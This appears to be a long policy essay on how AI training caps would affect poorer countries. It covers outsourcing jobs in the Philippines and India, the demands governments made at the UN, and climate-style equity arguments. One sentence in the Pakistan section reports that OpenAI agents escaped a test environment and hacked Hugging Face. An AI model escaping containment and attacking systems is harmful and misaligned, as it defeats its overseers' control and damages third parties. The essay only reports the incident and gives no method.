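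The gap does widen in a scenario where Cerutti and colleagues halve access for every poorer group except China, to represent export controls and chip shortages. In the high case, this lowers the poorer groups' GDP by about one percentage point and hardly affects rich countries. This scenario is much closer to a government keeping its companies' models from foreigners than to a treaty that binds everyone.

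### When stronger AI is the competitor

All these numbers are based on the assumption that AI makes a country's workers more productive. But AI could also mean that foreign customers no longer need those workers. In that case, restraint would protect an industrial path some poorer countries are already on.

Deric Cheng's *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes development as a ladder, on which a country starts with simple exports, learns from them and moves up. South Korea's income per person was $67 in 1953. The country sold textiles in the 1960s, moved into heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s, and reached about $33,000 per person by 2020. Korean firms could enter each market because their wages were low. In Cheng's example, a garment worker who earns $3 a day competes with an American who earns $150. That fifty-to-one wage gap makes up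 for shipping costs, worse roads and considerable inexperience.

AI that can do the same work for less than $3 a day would remove that advantage. Cheng expects exported office work to go first, because a company can replace a remote worker with software without building anything. Many countries had turned to this work because factories were already employing fewer people. Kenya, for instance, hopes to create a million outsourcing jobs in five years. Cheng also thinks that AI will make factories more expensive to equip, which would keep newcomers out, and that exporters with fewer workers will pass on fewer skills. He cites a prediction that Bangladesh could lose up to 60 percent of its garment jobs in 15 years.

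The argument about factories only weakly supports restraint. Cheng acknowledges that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing. Many of the machines he mentions, such as automatic fabric cutters and optical inspection systems, use narrow AI, which most treaty drafts do not restrict. A cap on training general models would not stop a garment factory in Turkey from buying a better cutter, but it might slow the development of robots that can handle unfamiliar tasks, which are a greater threat to sewing jobs.

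*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2022), by Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg and colleagues, models a version of Cheng's fear, in which robots replace workers in a world with one rich and one poor country. The rich country uses more robots because its wages are higher, so investment flows there and the poor country's GDP can fall for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, the poor country's exports also lose value relative to its imports, and its GDP may fall permanently. The permanent loss depends on assuming that machines compete with the kind of labour poor countries have most of. Language models compete more directly with office workers, of whom Malawi has few and the Philippines has many.

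The IMF's global model could hardly have produced such a result because it has no unemployment and lets workers move between sectors at the same wage. It also treats administrative and support services as non-tradable. The international classification of industries includes call centres in those services, so the model treats one of the Philippines' largest exports as a local service. It does count exported software as tradable.

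### Call centres

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant helped them solve 15 percent more problems per hour. A call centre with the same number of customers could then manage with about 13 percent fewer hours of work (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87). To keep employment from falling, companies would have to respond to lower prices by buying at least 15 percent more support. The study covered AI that assists agents, whereas AI that answers customers by itself replaces the agent on every call it completes.

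The number of call-centre workers worldwide has started to fall. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts it 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the 62 earlier quarterly readings, which go back to 2009. The latest quarter had the steepest fall.

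The decline in call-centre jobs began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then stalled or declined while other office jobs kept growing, so a general economic slump is an unlikely explanation.

Revelio Labs found that about half of the workers who move end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money, whereas the IMF assumes that people can change sectors without losing pay. Only 10.8 percent move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Call centres have been one of the main ways for women and young people in these countries to get a first office job, so losing them would do damage beyond the lost wages.

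Job data from the Philippines seem to contradict all this. The country's contact-centre association reports a 4 percent rise to 1.68 million workers, or about 60,000 to 70,000 more people (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026). *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the wider outsourcing industry, which includes software and back-office work, at 1.9 million people and $40 billion in revenue in 2025.

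But the world total can fall while the Philippines gains, if companies move work there from richer countries. Suppose a country has 16 percent of a market that then shrinks by 5 percent. If its share rises to 17.5 percent, it still adds about 4 percent to its own workforce. The gain lasts only as long as there is work left to move. AI may be helping companies move it, since an agent in Manila with a translation tool can serve customers in Osaka. Fortune (2026) reports that an early translation tool on eBay increased international exports by 17.5 percent, and quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that AI is now making labour easier to trade in the same way.

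The industry no longer expects to grow mainly by hiring. Jack Madrid, the outgoing head of its main association, said the strategy had shifted from adding staff to developing skills for AI and more valuable work (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026). *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes revenue from exported services as still rising while job growth slows. This could mean that Filipinos are moving up Cheng's ladder, or equally that there are fewer jobs on it.

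### Indian software services

India's technology industry sells more software and consulting than call-centre work, so it pays better and has more to lose. Indian technology companies earned about $283 billion in the year to March 2025, including $224 billion from exports, according to their association, Nasscom. They employed 5.8 million people, after adding about 126,000 that year. Revenue grew about 5 percent, but the workforce grew only slightly more than 2 percent.

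Later in 2025 the largest company, Tata Consultancy Services, shed almost 20,000 employees in a single quarter. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI productivity was the reason. Executives have an interest in attributing job cuts to something other than automation, while AI companies have an interest in attributing them to AI. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes automation as starting to take over tasks that workers in both countries used to do. The BIS bulletin that predicts gains for emerging economies as a whole also mentions early evidence of harm to call centres and outsourcing in the two countries.

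These figures show that hiring slowed but did not collapse. Most of them predate the AI models of 2026, which are much better at programming than the models Indian firms were using in early 2025.

### What restraint would do to the Philippines

A rough calculation compares the two effects, in today's dollars, for a single year ten years after a freeze on training more capable models.

Outsourcing was 8.5 percent of Philippine GDP, according to an OECD survey quoted in *Philippine Call Centers Hit $42B as Agentic AI Splits Industry*. If the industry's $40 billion is that share, GDP is about $470 billion. The IMF's model says AI would raise it by 1 percent in the low case and 3 percent in the high one. People could still get some of that gain from models that already exist. The calculation supposes that half of it needs better ones, which is a guess. The yearly income that restraint gives up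 is then

$470 billion × 1% × ½ ≈ $2.4 billion

in the low case, and $7.1 billion in the high one.

On the other side is the export income that restraint protects. Stronger AI might take 10 percent of the industry's sales or 50 percent, beyond what existing models will take anyway. The country would not lose the whole amount. Some of the revenue pays for imported equipment or goes to foreign owners, and most displaced workers would find something else to do for less pay. If the country loses 40 cents for each dollar of sales, the protected income is

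$40 billion × 10% × 0.4 = $1.6 billion

in the low case, and $8 billion in the high one.

The table subtracts the lost gains from the protected income. A positive number means the Philippines is better off with restraint.

| | AI would add 1% to GDP | AI would add 3% to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI would take 10% of outsourcing sales | −$0.8 billion | −$5.5 billion |
| Stronger AI would take 50% of outsourcing sales | +$5.6 billion | +$0.9 billion |

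AI that can raise GDP by 3 percent can probably also do a lot of office work, while AI that barely raises GDP probably cannot. The top-left and bottom-right cases are therefore more plausible than the other two. The result is a gain in one and a loss in the other, each less than 0.2 percent of GDP.

Restraint leaves the country better off if it saves at least 15 percent of outsourcing sales in the low-productivity case, or 44 percent in the high-productivity case. Those thresholds fall to 10 and 29 percent if each dollar of lost sales costs the country 60 cents because call-centre workers' spending supports many other jobs.

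Restraint could protect only the work that existing models can't do, and that might not be much. Revelio Labs reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. If today's models can achieve that, companies will continue to replace workers during a freeze, and the Philippines would lose both the jobs and the benefits of better AI. A government that wanted to protect the jobs would need to limit how companies use AI, which a training cap doesn't do.

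The industry itself expects revenue of between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion in 2028, according to *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026). Even the lower figure is more than it earns now, so it is not forecasting anything like the 50 percent loss, though a trade association would be unlikely to announce such a loss even if it expected one. The two forecasts differ by $7.2 billion, which is about as much as restraint would cost the country in the high productivity case.

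India depends less on this trade, with technology exports of nearly 6 percent of GDP in the year to March 2025. On the same assumptions, restraint would have to save between about a fifth and two-thirds of those exports to leave India better off. It could do so if AI would otherwise learn to do most of a programmer's job, but that is a lot to expect from a freeze that leaves current models in use.

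Malawi has very little outsourcing to protect, so restraint almost certainly costs it something in this calculation. Half of the gain the IMF estimates for its group would be worth about $2 to $6 per Malawian a year, which is small but still matters in a country where the average income is around $500. Malawi also loses the hope of building an outsourcing industry later if AI has already taken over the work. These figures leave out the lives that better medicine might save and any disaster that restraint might prevent.

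### Why the sign is still unknown

The models can't settle whether restraint would help or harm a country like the Philippines, because they disagree so widely about AI's effect on productivity. Cerutti and colleagues compare two estimates for the United States that use the same method. Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, that using it will be profitable in 23 percent of those, and that it then saves 27 percent of labour costs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 60, 50 and 40 percent. Multiplying gives

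0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 ≈ 1.2% and 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 12%.

After allowing for labour's share of total costs, the two estimates of the productivity gain over ten years are about 0.7 percent and 6.8 percent. The tenfold difference comes entirely from three inputs that nobody can yet observe for a whole economy.

AI has also advanced faster than the evidence behind the models' inputs. Many models use a saving of about 30 percent, which comes from experiments with early systems, but the IMF's Africa team points to newer studies that find gains of almost 60 percent for programmers. If savings are higher, poorer economies lose more from restraint, but restraint also becomes more valuable to them because a client needs fewer programmers in Bengaluru for the same job.

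The job data have the opposite weakness. They describe something real but cover only a few years and the AI that companies have already installed. The eight quarters of decline could also reflect companies cutting extra support staff they hired during the pandemic, or customers' long-running move from phone calls to apps. Revelio Labs' comparison with other office jobs rules out a general slump, but not causes specific to call centres. The Philippine figures come from associations that lobby for the industry. Even a perfect count of jobs in 2025 would not show how many a model trained in 2028 might replace.

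Entry-level hiring would probably give an earlier warning than total employment. Call centres lose and replace a large part of their staff every year, so a company can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. The Straits Times names entry-level opportunities as the Philippine industry's main challenge, even though the industry's total workforce is growing. If those jobs disappear first, the people harmed by stronger AI will be school leavers who never get hired, and layoff counts will not include them.

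## What governments and civil society in poorer countries ask for

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had done so, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Speakers from poorer countries talked mostly about control and access, and much less about what they would lose in a slowdown.

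A government can ask for a right to build AI, a right to use it, or a say in the rules. A cap on training would mainly restrict building, but a country might gain a say if the treaty imposing the cap set up a body in which every state had a vote. The table sorts some of the requests that leaders and ministers made in New York. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) and *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (IANS, 2026) report these requests.

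| Country | What its representatives asked for | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| India | Freedom to develop its own models | Build |
| Malaysia | A part in innovation and decisions, beyond hosting data centres | Build, say |
| DR Congo | A part in design and standards, and a fund for skills and institutions | Build, say |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more processing of minerals at home | Build, say |
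| Bangladesh | Affordable access, technology transfer and skills | Use, build |
| Pakistan | Decisions in UN forums open to every state, and equitable access | Say, use |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Say |

### Pakistan's condition for slowing down

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the dangers of increasingly capable AI. It followed several alarming incidents, including one in July in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Sam Altman told the council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo held elected seats on the council, so two poorer nations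 could answer him and Dario Amodei directly.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, accepted more of the case for restraint than most. He said that people must keep the power to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow and what kinds it gains, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his concern that a few countries or companies could set the pace while restrictions hold everyone else back, turning a safety policy into a way of shutting others out. He wanted governments to settle the matter in UN forums, because decisions about such risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

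Dar's condition is about who decides and whom the limits bind, so a strict cap could meet it as easily as a loose one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would not meet it, because only the United States and China would have a veto. His warning about wider gaps applies better to restrictions on foreigners' access than to a slowdown that binds everyone. Access restrictions also widen the gap in the International Monetary Fund's model.

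Dar told the council that Pakistan was a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated. Pakistan joined without waiting for a forum of all states. Because China is one of the few countries that could set the pace on AI, Pakistan seems to object less to powerful countries leading than to being left out.

### India, Malaysia and Congo on building

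India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, most plainly claimed a right to build AI. He told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. The Indian government is funding such models and had unveiled a series called Chariot-1 by December, according to *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* (Lan, 2026), a column in a Chinese state newspaper.

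India's position conflicts with some proposals for restraint but not others, because a right to one's own models does not necessarily include a right to the most powerful ones. Jaishankar spoke of models that suit each nation's goals and priorities, and a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would leave plenty of room for those. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would not, because Sarvam's largest model has already come close to it.

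Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions. He wanted developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", and he objected to their bearing the burden on water, energy and land while most of the income goes elsewhere. Malaysia already bears this burden in Johor, where it comes from the present AI boom, with no treaty in force. A halt to large training runs would slow the construction that strains Malaysia's water supply, but Malaysian data centres would lose some customers and the country would be no closer to being a partner in innovation.

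Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that she objected to receiving standards that these countries had little part in writing. On the same day, Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister made a similar link and called for more mineral processing in Africa.

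Congo, then, could build an industry around AI by refining metal long before it trains a model. A ban on large training runs would not stop anyone from building a refinery, but a limit on chip production could still hurt Congo, because fewer data centres would mean somewhat less demand for the metals used in them. Congo's two requests also need different answers, since a seat on a standards committee would satisfy its complaint about rules but not its complaint about being only a user.

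### Access and the BRICS declaration

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for affordable access to modern technology, along with the skills and technology transfer that would let people do more with it. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, went further and attacked the case for caution. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said, and he listed health care, education, farming and government among the things AI could improve. Jahangir and Hendrix present this as a rejection of putting risk first. A government that doubts the danger will see restraint as a loss with no benefit, even if the loss is small.

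The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and several newer members, met in New Delhi shortly before the UN debate. In their declaration, the leaders asked for access to AI, safety, security and cooperation, particularly for the Global South, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion piece in an Indian newspaper, MK (2026) calls this a missed opportunity because the heads of the leading companies were warning about the speed of development at the time.

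The omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei published his essay on 12 September, when the leaders were already in Delhi, and diplomats usually negotiate such declarations for weeks beforehand. But campaigners had been proposing pauses since 2023, so the idea was not new. The declaration also needed the agreement of China, which trains frontier models. China's president, Xi Jinping, used the summit to offer cooperation on open-source AI, which would give the other members systems to use and Chinese developers more users.

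Some requests for access were far more modest. At an event during the UN week, Margaret Odera, a community health worker in Nairobi, said her grandmother speaks Luhya but neither English nor Kiswahili, and asked whether AI would be able to translate Luhya. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) also reports that the Gates Foundation had brought together 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, to help 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages use AI within five years. A strict cap could hinder the effort if it meant training new general models, but need not if better data and small adaptations were enough.

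Benin's finance minister, Aristide Medenou, wanted help identifying poor people. The government's register of households covers every municipality but includes only about a third of the country's poor. Neighbouring Togo used satellite images and machine learning to target cash payments during the pandemic, which made the payments about 42 percent more effective. Such programmes use narrow AI, so even the strictest treaty drafts would allow one in Benin.

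### Brazil, Argentina and India on speed

Few governments said explicitly whether they wanted frontier AI to move faster or slower. Brazil and Spain urged restraint, according to SDGCounting and Kickert, while President Trump promised faster development. Brazil had joined the BRICS declaration only days before, so it apparently saw no contradiction in wanting both access and caution. But restraint in a speech can mean anything from a cap on training to more careful use, so Brazil's call for it does not show support for any particular draft.

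Argentina took the other side. President Javier Milei said that government control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create, and promised not to regulate in advance. Brazil and Argentina are neighbours with broadly similar incomes, and neither trains frontier models, so their governments' politics probably explain the disagreement better than what each country stands to lose.

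India's position is harder to classify. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say that India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI, so its more immediate concern is spreading AI more widely and managing the consequences. This explains well why Indian ministers talk about adoption, but a slowdown could still affect India, since the strictest caps would bind Indian developers too.

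MK wants India to support a slowdown and bargain over its terms. The pause would be temporary, with a fixed review date. Outside evaluators would work inside the frontier companies, and governments would agree in advance on capability levels that would trigger more testing or a halt. In return, poorer countries would get wider access, public computing and systems in local languages. Without these, MK writes, a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". MK also says that India has not yet made the case for slowing anything, so the proposal does not describe current government policy.

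Three days after Amodei's essay, Nitin Desai published *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (Business Standard, 2026). He wants to keep India from becoming dependent on others and to retain some control over AI. In the climate debate, he had argued for a per-person limit on emissions, to divide something limited fairly. But even a generous share of AI would not meet his concern if a foreign company could withdraw it.

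### Getting a vote

The United States, which has the most compute, objects to giving poorer countries a say in the rules, even though this request should cost the least to grant because it requires no chips and little money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that talks about AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Countries are therefore working in groups of different sizes. The United States and China have a narrow agreement on AI incidents. Finland and Norway launched an appeal, initially backed by 22 leaders, for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. Only the UN process includes every country, and its next Global Dialogue on AI Governance will be in New York in May 2027. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, compared AI with climate change and said developing countries should have an equal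 voice on both.

An equal voice would also change the rules themselves. If every state had a vote, governments that share Nigeria's view could loosen the limits, and governments that share Brazil's could resist them. People who support restraint because they fear a catastrophe would have to decide how much risk of one they would accept for a treaty that more countries see as legitimate.

### The South Centre: access without capability

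The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July that countries that get access to AI but cannot make good use of it are still left out (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

The South Centre mainly means the capability to use AI, which requires electricity, internet access, computing power, finance, skills and institutions that can test AI systems. Elsewhere it also mentions building AI, but a country could acquire nearly everything on this list without training a large model.

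The South Centre made seven requests:

- control over national data that companies use for training, and a share of the benefits;
- more finance for AI infrastructure, including a proposed Global Fund on AI;
- partnerships to build skills and institutions, including between developing countries;
- mandatory knowledge sharing and technology transfer;
- open-source AI that countries can adapt to their own languages and cultures;
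- national rules that work together without being identical;
- a real part in setting standards, safety approaches and tests.

Two of these requests clearly conflict with the strictest draft. A duty to transfer technology would conflict with its ban on teaching or publishing certain research, and new open models could be trained only within its limits. Identical limits for every country would also be hard to reconcile with the wish for national rules to differ. The draft would mostly not affect the other requests. A fund could pay for power, connections and supervised computers during a halt, even if governments had not settled the argument about frontier models.

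### What the civil-society networks want differentiated

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement on 3 July. The forum has 45 member organisations and the alliance 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). CIPESA (2026), a member that works on digital policy in East and Southern Africa, published the full text. One of the statement's five demands is that governments apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to cooperation on AI.

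Under the climate treaties, countries differ both in how much they must cut emissions and in what they must pay. The networks ask only for differences in support. They want global commitments to support "regenerative, locally-led, AI infrastructures and models in the South". They do not propose a cap on training that exempts poorer countries, or treat past training runs as a debt, as diplomats do with past emissions.

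Their reason for the difference is economic power. They argue that a few companies and countries have captured most of the value of data and AI, and that rules on trade, tax and intellectual property then move wealth from South to North, which leaves developing countries less able to build infrastructure and skills. The shared problem is the human and environmental cost of this. The argument resembles the part of the Rio Declaration about the technology and money that rich countries command, but it also alleges harm.

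The networks don't say which countries should pay, how much, or by what formula. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, describes the division as one between developed and developing countries. Yet the networks blame American and Chinese corporations, which they say control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity, and China counts as a developing country under the climate convention.

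How much each country owes would depend heavily on the formula. Suppose governments wanted to raise $1 billion and charged each country by its share of the world's AI compute. On Epoch AI's figures for chips delivered since 2022, the United States would pay about $720 million and China $100 million. If they used the climate convention's list of donor countries instead, Portugal would have to contribute but China would not. A formula based on compute fits the networks' complaint better, but it would also charge Malaysia for chips owned by foreign companies, unless it assigned chips to the owner's country rather than the country where they are located.

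The networks want a moratorium on the sale and use of AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as remote face recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. Many of these are narrow systems that a cap on general models would not cover, and a company could train the largest model in history without breaking the moratorium. According to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*, the alliance similarly asked for agreed red lines on applications in its own submission.

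Other parts of the statement could still affect general AI. The networks want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for acting against a serious danger before it is certain, and supporters of restraint could cite that request. The harms the networks have in mind are to rights, democracy, the environment and marginalised people. They also ask for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which a central hub would coordinate research centres and give people in developing countries access to public computing. The strictest draft would allow such a facility under inspection but forbid it from training anything above the ceiling.

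The South Centre and the networks both made their statements two months before the heads of the companies called for a slower pace, so the fact that they didn't mention slowing frontier AI development doesn't mean they rejected the idea.

### Public opinion

Ministers and campaigners may not want what most people in their countries want. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited and 16 percent more excited than concerned. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, about the same as in the United States.

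Many people in poorer countries had little to base an opinion on. Only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, not about slowing the development of more powerful models. People who worry about faked videos might not care how large the next training run is, and some who are excited about AI might be glad to wait for a safer version. A useful survey would describe the trade-off, such as waiting five years for better medical advice in return for a lower risk of disaster. It would also have to reach people who are offline, since they have the most to gain from access.

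### Demands as bargaining positions

A government's demand depends on what it thinks others will pay as well as on what it would lose. Suppose restraint costs a country L and prevents harm worth H to it, and that its cooperation is worth V to the other members. Then both sides gain from any payment in the range

L − H ≤ payment ≤ V.

A sensible negotiator starts near the top of the range. If L − H is $50 million for each of two countries, but the first country's participation is worth $1 billion to the others and the second's only $60 million, the first can ask for more than sixteen times as much. Both lose the same amount. Even a country that would gain from restraint, because H is larger than L, has a reason to ask for money.

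Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports to raise the price, so its ministers mention minerals for good reason. India has a market that AI companies want. Malawi has neither, but if it asked for little, that would not mean its people had less to lose. The strictest draft weakens all three countries' bargaining positions, because its members could enforce the limits on countries that stayed out and so would need to offer them less for their consent.

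A government's actions are usually better evidence of its priorities than its statements. India spends public money on its own models, and its officials pressed Washington for an assurance against sudden cutoffs, so it evidently values both building AI and having secure access to it. Neither fact shows how many better diagnoses or software contracts a slowdown would prevent. Bangladesh and Congo warned in nearly the same words that the digital divide could become an AI divide, but they have different stakes in AI. Bangladesh has garment jobs that better robots might take, while Congo has mines that would supply the data centres.

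## How the equity claim changes when few countries can build

A government can ask for money, technology or a vote without being owed them, so it needs an argument to show that AI restraint creates an obligation to poorer nations. The obvious one to adapt is the climate argument. Some of its premises also hold for AI, but they support different remedies.

### The climate premises applied to AI

Almost every country burns fossil fuel, but only American and Chinese developers train frontier models, so a cap at the frontier forbids nothing that Malawi could do. The comparison with climate limits fits better as the cap gets lower, because many middle-income countries could afford a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and India has nearly completed one.

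Countries developing AI mostly don't draw on a shared budget, as they do when they emit carbon dioxide. If Texas emits a tonne less, Malawi can emit a tonne more within the same budget. But a training run in Texas uses up nothing that a Malawian developer will need later, except chips, and factories keep making those. The run may even help that developer, since published methods and weights make later work cheaper.

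A treaty could create a budget by capping the world's total training, but the usual reason for restraint doesn't call for one. Warming depends on the sum of all countries' emissions. If the danger comes from the first model too capable for anyone to control, it depends on the largest run anywhere:

warming depends on E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ; danger depends on the largest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

where E is a country's emissions and T its biggest training run. If the United States gives up a dangerous run, the same run in India becomes no safer. American restraint therefore frees no room for anyone else.

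The case would be different if every large run carried its own small chance of disaster. With a chance p per run, the chance of at least one disaster in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so ten runs at 1 percent each would carry a 9.6 percent chance. Countries could then argue about who gets the ten runs. But one shared laboratory could serve every country with fewer runs, so sharing the resulting models would still make more sense than sharing the runs.

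Unlike Britain's coal emissions, which reduced how much Malawi can emit, OpenAI's training of GPT-4 did not reduce how much Malawi can train. Past training is still grounds for two complaints. First, a cap on training would protect the companies already ahead. Second, American and Chinese developers did most of the work that made restraint seem necessary, so it is fair for their countries to bear more of the burden. This holds even if poorer countries never planned to train such models, just as a factory that contaminates a river should pay for the clean-up whether or not the villagers downstream planned to build a factory.

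Every rich country needed a lot of energy to become rich, but none needed frontier AI. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they accept that many ordinary uses of AI may not be necessary for human rights at present. They expect this could change, because a decent minimum depends partly on the technology of the time. Few people in 1920 could have complained that their clinic had no antibiotics, but anyone could now. If AI diagnosis becomes as normal as antibiotics are today, a Malawian's claim to it will be much stronger.

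The last premise is about who suffers if nobody holds back. Human extinction would affect every country, but a smaller disaster might harm some more than others. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that misuse of AI, such as to make biological weapons, could do more harm in low- and middle-income countries because they have fewer resources to respond. This premise holds for AI, but it gives poorer countries a reason to want restraint.

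### A quarter of a training run

Suppose a treaty capped the world's training at 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough for 100 runs at the strictest draft's ceiling of 10²⁴, and divided it equally among 8.18 billion people. Each person would get

10²⁶ ÷ (8.18 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP,

or about half a minute on one H100 at the useful training speed assumed earlier.

| | People | Yearly share (FLOP) | Runs at the ceiling |
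|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 21 million | 2.6 × 10²³ | 0.26 |
| India | 1.45 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 18 |

The shares are equal per person but far from equally useful. A family that uses a small part of its carbon allowance can still cook a meal. With a quarter of the compute for a full training run, Malawi could train a model with roughly half the parameters on half the text. The model would work, but people could download better ones for free, so Malawi's share is useful only if its model beats those at some task. It might do so in Chichewa, but so little Chichewa text exists that adapting an existing model would use only a small part of the allowance.

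Malawi could save its allowance for four years and do one full run, though the resulting model might be unremarkable by then. It could pool its allowance with the rest of Africa, whose roughly 1.5 billion people would together have about 18 runs a year. It could also sell its allowance. If a foreign developer paid $10 million for the right to a full run, Malawi's share would bring in $2.6 million a year, or 12 cents per person.

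Inference is much easier to divide than training. With the illustrative 100-billion-parameter model, 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations produce about 61 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and a person can use even one of them. An equal share of AI use would so benefit Malawians in a way that an equal share of training would not.

### Losses compared with what

Most poorer countries could not build frontier models anyway, so how much they lose under restraint depends on the alternative it is compared with. The International Monetary Fund's ten-year estimates for its low-income group, which includes Nigeria, can serve as an example if we again assume that restraint turns the high case into the low one.

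| Compared with | GDP change without restraint | GDP change with restraint | Effect of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present course | +2.7% | +0.9% | −1.8 points |
| The same gain as the United States | +5.4% | +0.9% | −4.5 points |
| A disaster that halves income | −50% | +0.9% | +50.9 points |

Anyone who uses the second row blames restraint for a loss of 4.5 points, although 2.7 of those points come from weaker infrastructure, fewer skills and different kinds of jobs, which no treaty caused. The first row leaves out the possibility of disaster, and disaster is certain in the third.

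A fair estimate combines the first and third rows. If p is the chance of the disaster without restraint, and restraint removes the danger entirely, these countries are better off with restraint when

2.7 − 52.7 × p < 0.9, or p > 3.4%.

If restraint removes only half the danger, the break-even chance is about 6.6 percent. This figure counts only income, not deaths from the disaster or from diseases that better AI might have cured.

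A treaty makes Nigeria worse off if Nigeria would do better on the present course, taking that course's risks into account. Equal capacity is relevant to whether the world was fair before the treaty. But a treaty can make an existing inequality permanent. If Nigeria would have caught up in 20 years and a cap prevents it, the cap is responsible for the gap after that.

### What a latecomer might build

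Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, warn against assuming that developers in countries like India will never be able to build highly capable AI. They note that India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and cite a 2022 index in which Indian developers contributed 24 percent of the AI projects on the software-sharing site GitHub, compared with 14 percent from the United States. Sarvam's models and China's rise support their warning.

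A right that a country cannot use yet may still be valuable. Its value is roughly the chance that the country will be able to use it, multiplied by the gain and reduced for the wait. Suppose India has a 20 percent chance of building, in ten years, an industry that adds $20 billion a year to its income. Discounted at 5 percent a year, that chance is worth

0.2 × $20 billion × e^(−0.5) ≈ $2.4 billion a year,

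or about $1.70 per Indian. If Malawi has a 1 percent chance of an industry worth $50 million a year, the same formula gives about a cent and a half per Malawian. These inputs are guesses, but India is clearly far more likely than Malawi to use such a right.

One could reply that nobody should have the option of building a model that might kill everyone. The option shrinks even without a treaty, since on the earlier estimate a developer with a fixed budget falls half a year further behind the leaders every year. These are good reasons to refuse latecomers an exemption, but they don't justify protecting the leaders' position permanently. India could reasonably ask for a limit that expires unless members renew it, and for a rule that companies that already had large models get no priority when the limit rises.

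### The stake in preventing a disaster

Abungu and colleagues mainly examine how much influence countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could have over dangerous AI. These countries may host the supercomputers or data centres where developers train it. Their engineers can adapt open models, and their workers rate answers to help developers improve a model's behaviour. Such countries have also changed international rules before, as India did when it pressed for differentiated duties in the Paris Agreement.

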